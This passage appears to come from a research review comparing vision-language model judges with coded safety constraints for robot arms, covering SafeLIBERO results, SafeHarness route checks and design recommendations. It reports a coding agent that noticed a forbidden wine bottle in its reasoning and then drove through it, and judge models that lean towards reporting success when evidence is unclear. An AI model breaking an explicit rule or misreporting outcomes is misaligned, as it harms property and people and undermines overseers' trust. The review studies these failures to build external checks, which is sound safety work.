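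A short sequence of images did not help. When the models had to decide whether any of ten consecutive frames contained a violation, Gemini caught 37.6% of the unsafe sequences and GPT-5.5 caught 36.0%. Part of the problem is basic perception, since a model that doesn't know what the gripper is holding can hardly tell whether that object is about to knock over the wine bottle. GPT-5.5 correctly named the object closest to the gripper in 52.2% of images and the object in the gripper in 46.0%. Gemini's figures were 73.0% and 74.2%.

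Because of these results, Tabbara and colleagues did not use a vision-language model to define danger when they trained their own filter. They used a coded function,

$$h = d_{\min} - d_{\text{thresh}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance between the named objects and the whole arm, including anything it holds, and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is a margin of 2 cm. The simulator supplied the exact positions, so the code had a large advantage over models that saw only images. On a real robot, the function would inherit every error of the detector and the depth camera.

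Qwen3-VL-32B detected 83% of the dangerous scenes in HazardArena but only 33% of the unsafe moments in this contact test. The prompts and the mix of scenes differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the different kinds of question the tests ask. A model can use general knowledge about power banks to recognise that one doesn't belong on a cooktop, and in HazardArena it did so even without the image. Whether a gripper touches a bottle depends on a few pixels. Model judges are therefore better suited to questions about what an object is and what could happen to it, while code is better suited to questions about distance.

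Robot videos from other sources show a similar pattern. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether the robot had completed its task. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts.

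On FailBench, models tended to say the task had succeeded when the evidence was ambiguous, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised the best score by just over two points. FailBench measures task success, not safety, but a model with the same bias that judged safety would tend to report that a vase is fine when it can't see the vase properly.

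### Judges as a source of reward

A judge can also supply the reward or cost while a policy trains, but this requires far more model calls than writing the reward function once. If training takes 10 million simulated steps and the judge scores every tenth step, that is a million calls. By comparison, one Eureka search requests 80 reward functions from GPT-4, and ordinary code does the scoring.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, although it tests a vision-language model's judgments against the simulator's own reward rather than against code written by a language model. The simulator's reward uses exact information about the scene and served as an upper bound. The starting policy, which had learned by imitation, succeeded in 55.6% of trials. Further training raised this to 58.9% with the model's estimate of progress and to 60.7% with the simulator's reward.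 The model's estimate therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that the simulator's reward did, although that fraction is rough because the reported uncertainties on the three success rates range from 1.9 to 3.3 points. Adding up three kinds of judgment (progress, completion and a comparison of moments in time) gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. The experiment measured only task success.

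*RoboReward* (2026) found that current vision-language models are much worse at rewarding robot tasks than at similar work with ordinary images or text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that these models can also give conflicting rewards to the same motion when someone paraphrases the instruction. In the drawer example, "watch out for the vase" and "be careful with the vase" could then train the policy differently. Generated code can also depend on the wording, but it is written once, before training, and a builder can compare the code produced from each phrasing.

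To assess safety, a model could compare two moments and pick the safer one, without needing an absolute scale. In tests by Tabbara and colleagues, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 65.2% of pairs and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 57.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a correct comparison doesn't establish that either moment is safe.

*SafeVLA-Bench* used its coded safety specifications to label runs of the vision-language-action model π0.5 for further training. This training raised the share of runs without a violation from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. The specifications are part of the benchmark and rely on simulator data, so the result supports coded labels in general, but not model-written ones in particular.

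A model can also write a program that controls the robot directly, without a reward. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) tried this with GPT-4 on ten tasks, including pushing, insertion and work with two arms. Policies trained with GPT-4's rewards reached high success rates on most of the tasks, while its control programs solved none of the ten. That gap has since narrowed because newer models do much better with suitable tools.

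### An agent that knew the rule and broke it

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents obey a safety rule. The agent writes and runs a program step by step, draws on a memory of skills that worked before, and hands over to a trained policy for the final contact with an object. The paper cites reports that GPT-6 Astra, using tools of this kind, completes pick-and-place tasks on a real arm almost perfectly when judged only on task success.

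The tests use SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built for AEGIS. It has 16 simulated tabletop tasks, each with one added obstacle, such as a wine bottle, a mug or a moka pot. At Level I the obstacle stands next to the object the robot must handle, and at Level II it stands on the robot's natural path. The two levels make 32 scenes, each with 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Xu and colleagues ran ten episodes per scene, or 320 for each system.

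An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. Safe success means the robot completes the task and the obstacle stays where it is.

The prompt forbade the agent to touch the obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra and the stored skills, the agent completed 50.0% of the tasks, avoided collisions in 34.4% of episodes and achieved safe success in 18.8%, so it moved the obstacle in 62% of the episodes in which it completed the task. Its reasoning traces show that it had recognised the obstacle. In one scene, it mentioned the wine bottle and then moved the gripper straight through it on the way to a carton of orange juice.

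The stored skills made collisions more common at Level I. GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions in 50.6% of those episodes without the skills and 19.4% with them. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent had learned the skills in scenes without obstacles and replayed them instead of planning around the bottle. Using a newer model, GPT-5.5, with the same skills did not help either, and it achieved safe success in 31.3% of all episodes.

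Xu and colleagues also attribute the collisions to the length of the conversation. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, the model's input contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule is near the beginning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of length. A direct test would repeat the rule before every motion and measure whether collisions become less frequent.

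Policies that produce movements without writing code can violate rules too. Tabbara and colleagues show π0.5 grasping a bowl and repeatedly hitting a box after being instructed not to hit or grasp any object.

### Moving the check outside the model

SafeHarness, by Xu and colleagues, keeps the agent but no longer relies on it to remember the rule. A segmentation model first finds the target and the obstacle and draws a box around each. The agent then proposes a route as a list of waypoints, and separate code checks the route before the arm moves. The code rejects a route if the gripper, or an object it holds, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then propose new routes until the code accepts one.

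The same check runs on every segment during the motion. If the arm gets too close to the obstacle or stops more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, the agent replans from the arm's current position. It also plans a new route after each grasp, because a gripper holding a wine bottle needs more room than an empty one.

A second set of rules covers the moment of contact, when the gripper can't stay 12 cm away from an obstacle beside the target. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, it must approach from the clear direction farthest from the obstacle. If no direction is clear, the gripper turns so that its fingers open alongside the obstacle and not towards it, and it lowers a held object straight down.

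| System | Task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, a learned policy | 26.2% | 11.3% | not reported |
| π0.5, a learned policy | 57.8% | 17.1% | not reported |
| AEGIS with π0.5 | 67.5% | 68.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
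| SafeHarness with GPT-6 Astra | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

With SafeHarness, GPT-6 Astra moved the obstacle in about 4% of the episodes in which it completed the task, down from 62%. In most of the remaining failures, which made up 13.8% of all episodes, the robot avoided the obstacle but did not complete the task.

The comparison with AEGIS is less even than it looks in the table. The AEGIS scores are the ones Hu and colleagues published for the full 1,600 episodes. Their robot had 300 steps for most tasks and 550 for the longest, while SafeHarness allowed 900 steps and its successful runs averaged about 400. The extra time probably explains some of the difference in task success. It doesn't explain the difference in collision avoidance, because a longer run gives the arm more chances to hit something.

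AEGIS can change an unsafe command but can't choose another route or another side to grasp from, and more time might not fix that weakness. On the suite of long tasks, AEGIS lowered π0.5's task success from 54.3% to 46.3%, while SafeHarness with GPT-6 Astra reached 77.5%.

The agents with and without SafeHarness ran under the same conditions, so they provide the strongest evidence. Xu and colleagues also added each part separately to GPT-6 Astra with skills:

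| Added part | Collision avoidance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Contact rules only | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Route checks only | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Both | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The route checks account for most of the gain. The contact rules help mainly at Level I, where adding them to the route checks raised safe success from 65.0% to 83.8%.

Xu and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on a real six-joint arm that had to move a can or a bottle to a plate. Each system had 20 trials per task, with two obstacles in each scene. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.5% of trials and completed the task in 25.0%. The agent without SafeHarness avoided collisions in 45.0% and completed the task in 27.5%, while the agent with SafeHarness reached 82.5% and 65.0%. With 40 trials per system, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

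People wrote the check in SafeHarness and chose its distances of 12, 5 and 2 cm. The experiment supports enforcing a rule outside the model, regardless of who wrote the rule, but doesn't test whether a language model could write a good one. The distances are the same for a book and a wine bottle, so the system doesn't estimate how much room a fragile object needs. A useful experiment would replace the fixed distances with a generated function and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

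### Other scores on SafeLIBERO

Several later systems report results on SafeLIBERO, but a builder should check how the obstacle was identified before comparing them. AEGIS uses a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, to name it. *VLPSA* (2026), which protects the whole arm and the object in the gripper, replaces this step with correct labels from the simulator. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also relies on the simulator, which supplies the obstacle's position. The last two systems' scores therefore measure how well the controller avoids a known obstacle, and a builder whose robot must find the obstacle itself should expect lower ones.

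*WBAG* (2026) also protects the whole arm and the held object. Its version of the AEGIS baseline still uses a detector to locate the obstacle, but the simulator identifies it.

The definition of a collision varies too. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) explains that the original code adds up the obstacle's movement along the three axes and flags the episode if the sum exceeds 1 mm at any step. This counts a slight nudge as a failure but misses a touch that leaves the obstacle in place. The paper therefore recalculates some results with a 10 mm limit to separate nudges from larger knocks. *VLPSA* instead scans all contacts in the simulation.

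*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) counts contact with any obstacle other than the target. It adds a third level in which obstacles move towards the robot's path, so its filter needs their new positions at every step. The filter reads one part of the policy's own attention, the mechanism by which the network weighs parts of the image, so it doesn't have to call a separate judge.

### A judge that lists hazards for code to enforce

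AEGIS combines the two approaches by having a model name the obstacle and a barrier function keep the gripper away from it. IMPACT does the same with a model's grades for how well each object tolerates contact. The model makes the semantic judgment once, before the motion, and the code handles the distances at every step. This suits the strengths of both, but if the model names only one obstacle, the others are left unprotected. A better prompt would ask for every object the robot could damage, and the code would keep a default margin around anything the model didn't mention.

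### Code that calls a judge

A program can ask a model for a fact that no sensor provides. For a mug in the gripper, the code could look like this:

```python
def tilt_allowed(held_object):
    answer = ask_judge(camera_image(), f"Is the {held_object} empty?")
    return answer == "yes"   # "no", "unsure" and errors all forbid tilting
```

The program should call this function once after the grasp and store the result, because a call at every step would be slow and the answer might change during a pour. The builder still has to test the question on photographs of full and empty mugs, since a model biased towards the convenient answer will answer "yes" even when the photograph doesn't show the inside of the mug.

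*Code-as-Monitor* (2024) uses a vision-language model to write code that monitors the robot for failures while it works. The system represents the relevant objects and their parts as simple geometric elements, and the code checks in real time whether the required relations between them hold. It can detect failures that have happened or are about to happen. The model interprets the scene, but the repeated measurements don't depend on its visual judgments.

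An automatic check can agree closely with people when the hazard is well defined. In *SafeStage* (2026), evaluators built for the hazards in a simulated benchmark caught 98.8% of the violations that human reviewers identified in 240 recordings, and 95.8% of their alarms were correct. The tasks differ from those in the study by Tabbara and colleagues, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but builders can use these figures as a target.

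### A judge that reviews code

A second model can review generated constraints before the robot moves. It is more likely to find an error when asked a specific question than when asked only to approve the code. For the drawer task, the software could draw the forbidden region over the camera image and ask the reviewer to list every fragile object outside it. If the list includes the vase, the code or the detection is wrong.

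The inspector by Wu and colleagues judged 97.7% of its test cases correctly, which shows that review can work for lists of steps. Distances and angles are harder for a model to judge from an image, so the region's size should still be checked against labelled test points.

The model judge should be able to add a constraint or stop the robot, but not remove a constraint. Suppose the generated constraints cover 80% of dangerous scenes (an invented rate) and the judge checks every scene, missing 17% of the dangerous ones as Qwen3-VL-32B did in HazardArena. If their misses were independent, $0.20 \times 0.17 \approx 3\%$ of dangerous scenes would get past both. At Qwen3-VL-32B's level, the judge would also stop 14% of safe scenes, so people would soon want to switch it off unless they could easily overrule it.

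The independence assumption fails for the vase, because this judge caught none of HazardArena's property cases and would add nothing to the code there. A builder should test the code and judge together on each kind of hazard before relying on an average.

### Matching the design to the situation

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can write down the hazard as a measurement and whether the robot has to find the hazard by itself.

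| Situation | Suitable design | Main thing to test |
|---|---|---|
| The user names an object and a distance | A template or generated region, enforced by a planner or safety filter | Position and size of the region |
| The rule has an unusual shape, such as a camera's field of view | Generated code that a person has read | Points on both sides of the boundary |
| The user says "watch out for the vase" without a distance | Generated region with a default margin that the user can change | Clearance for the whole arm and anything it holds |
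| Nobody has named the hazards | A judge lists them, and code enforces a margin around each and a default margin around everything else | Missed hazards, counted by type |
| The request may itself be dangerous, such as putting a phone on a cooktop | A judge checks the request before planning and can refuse it | Pairs of similar safe and dangerous requests |
| The danger depends on a hidden state, such as a full mug | Code that uses a sensor, or calls a judge once and assumes the worse state if the answer is unclear | Wrong "empty" or "cold" answers |
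| New objects or people may enter the scene | Collision avoidance at every step, with a new call to the judge when something appears | Time from appearance to protection |
| A coding agent controls the arm | Checks outside the agent on every route and contact | Safe success, with and without stored skills |
| A policy trains for millions of steps | A coded cost, with a judge or a person reviewing samples of video | Harm that the cost doesn't measure |
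| The harm has no simple formula, such as a stack becoming unstable | A judge as a warning system, with slow motion and a person who can stop the robot | Missed failures and false alarms on labelled recordings |
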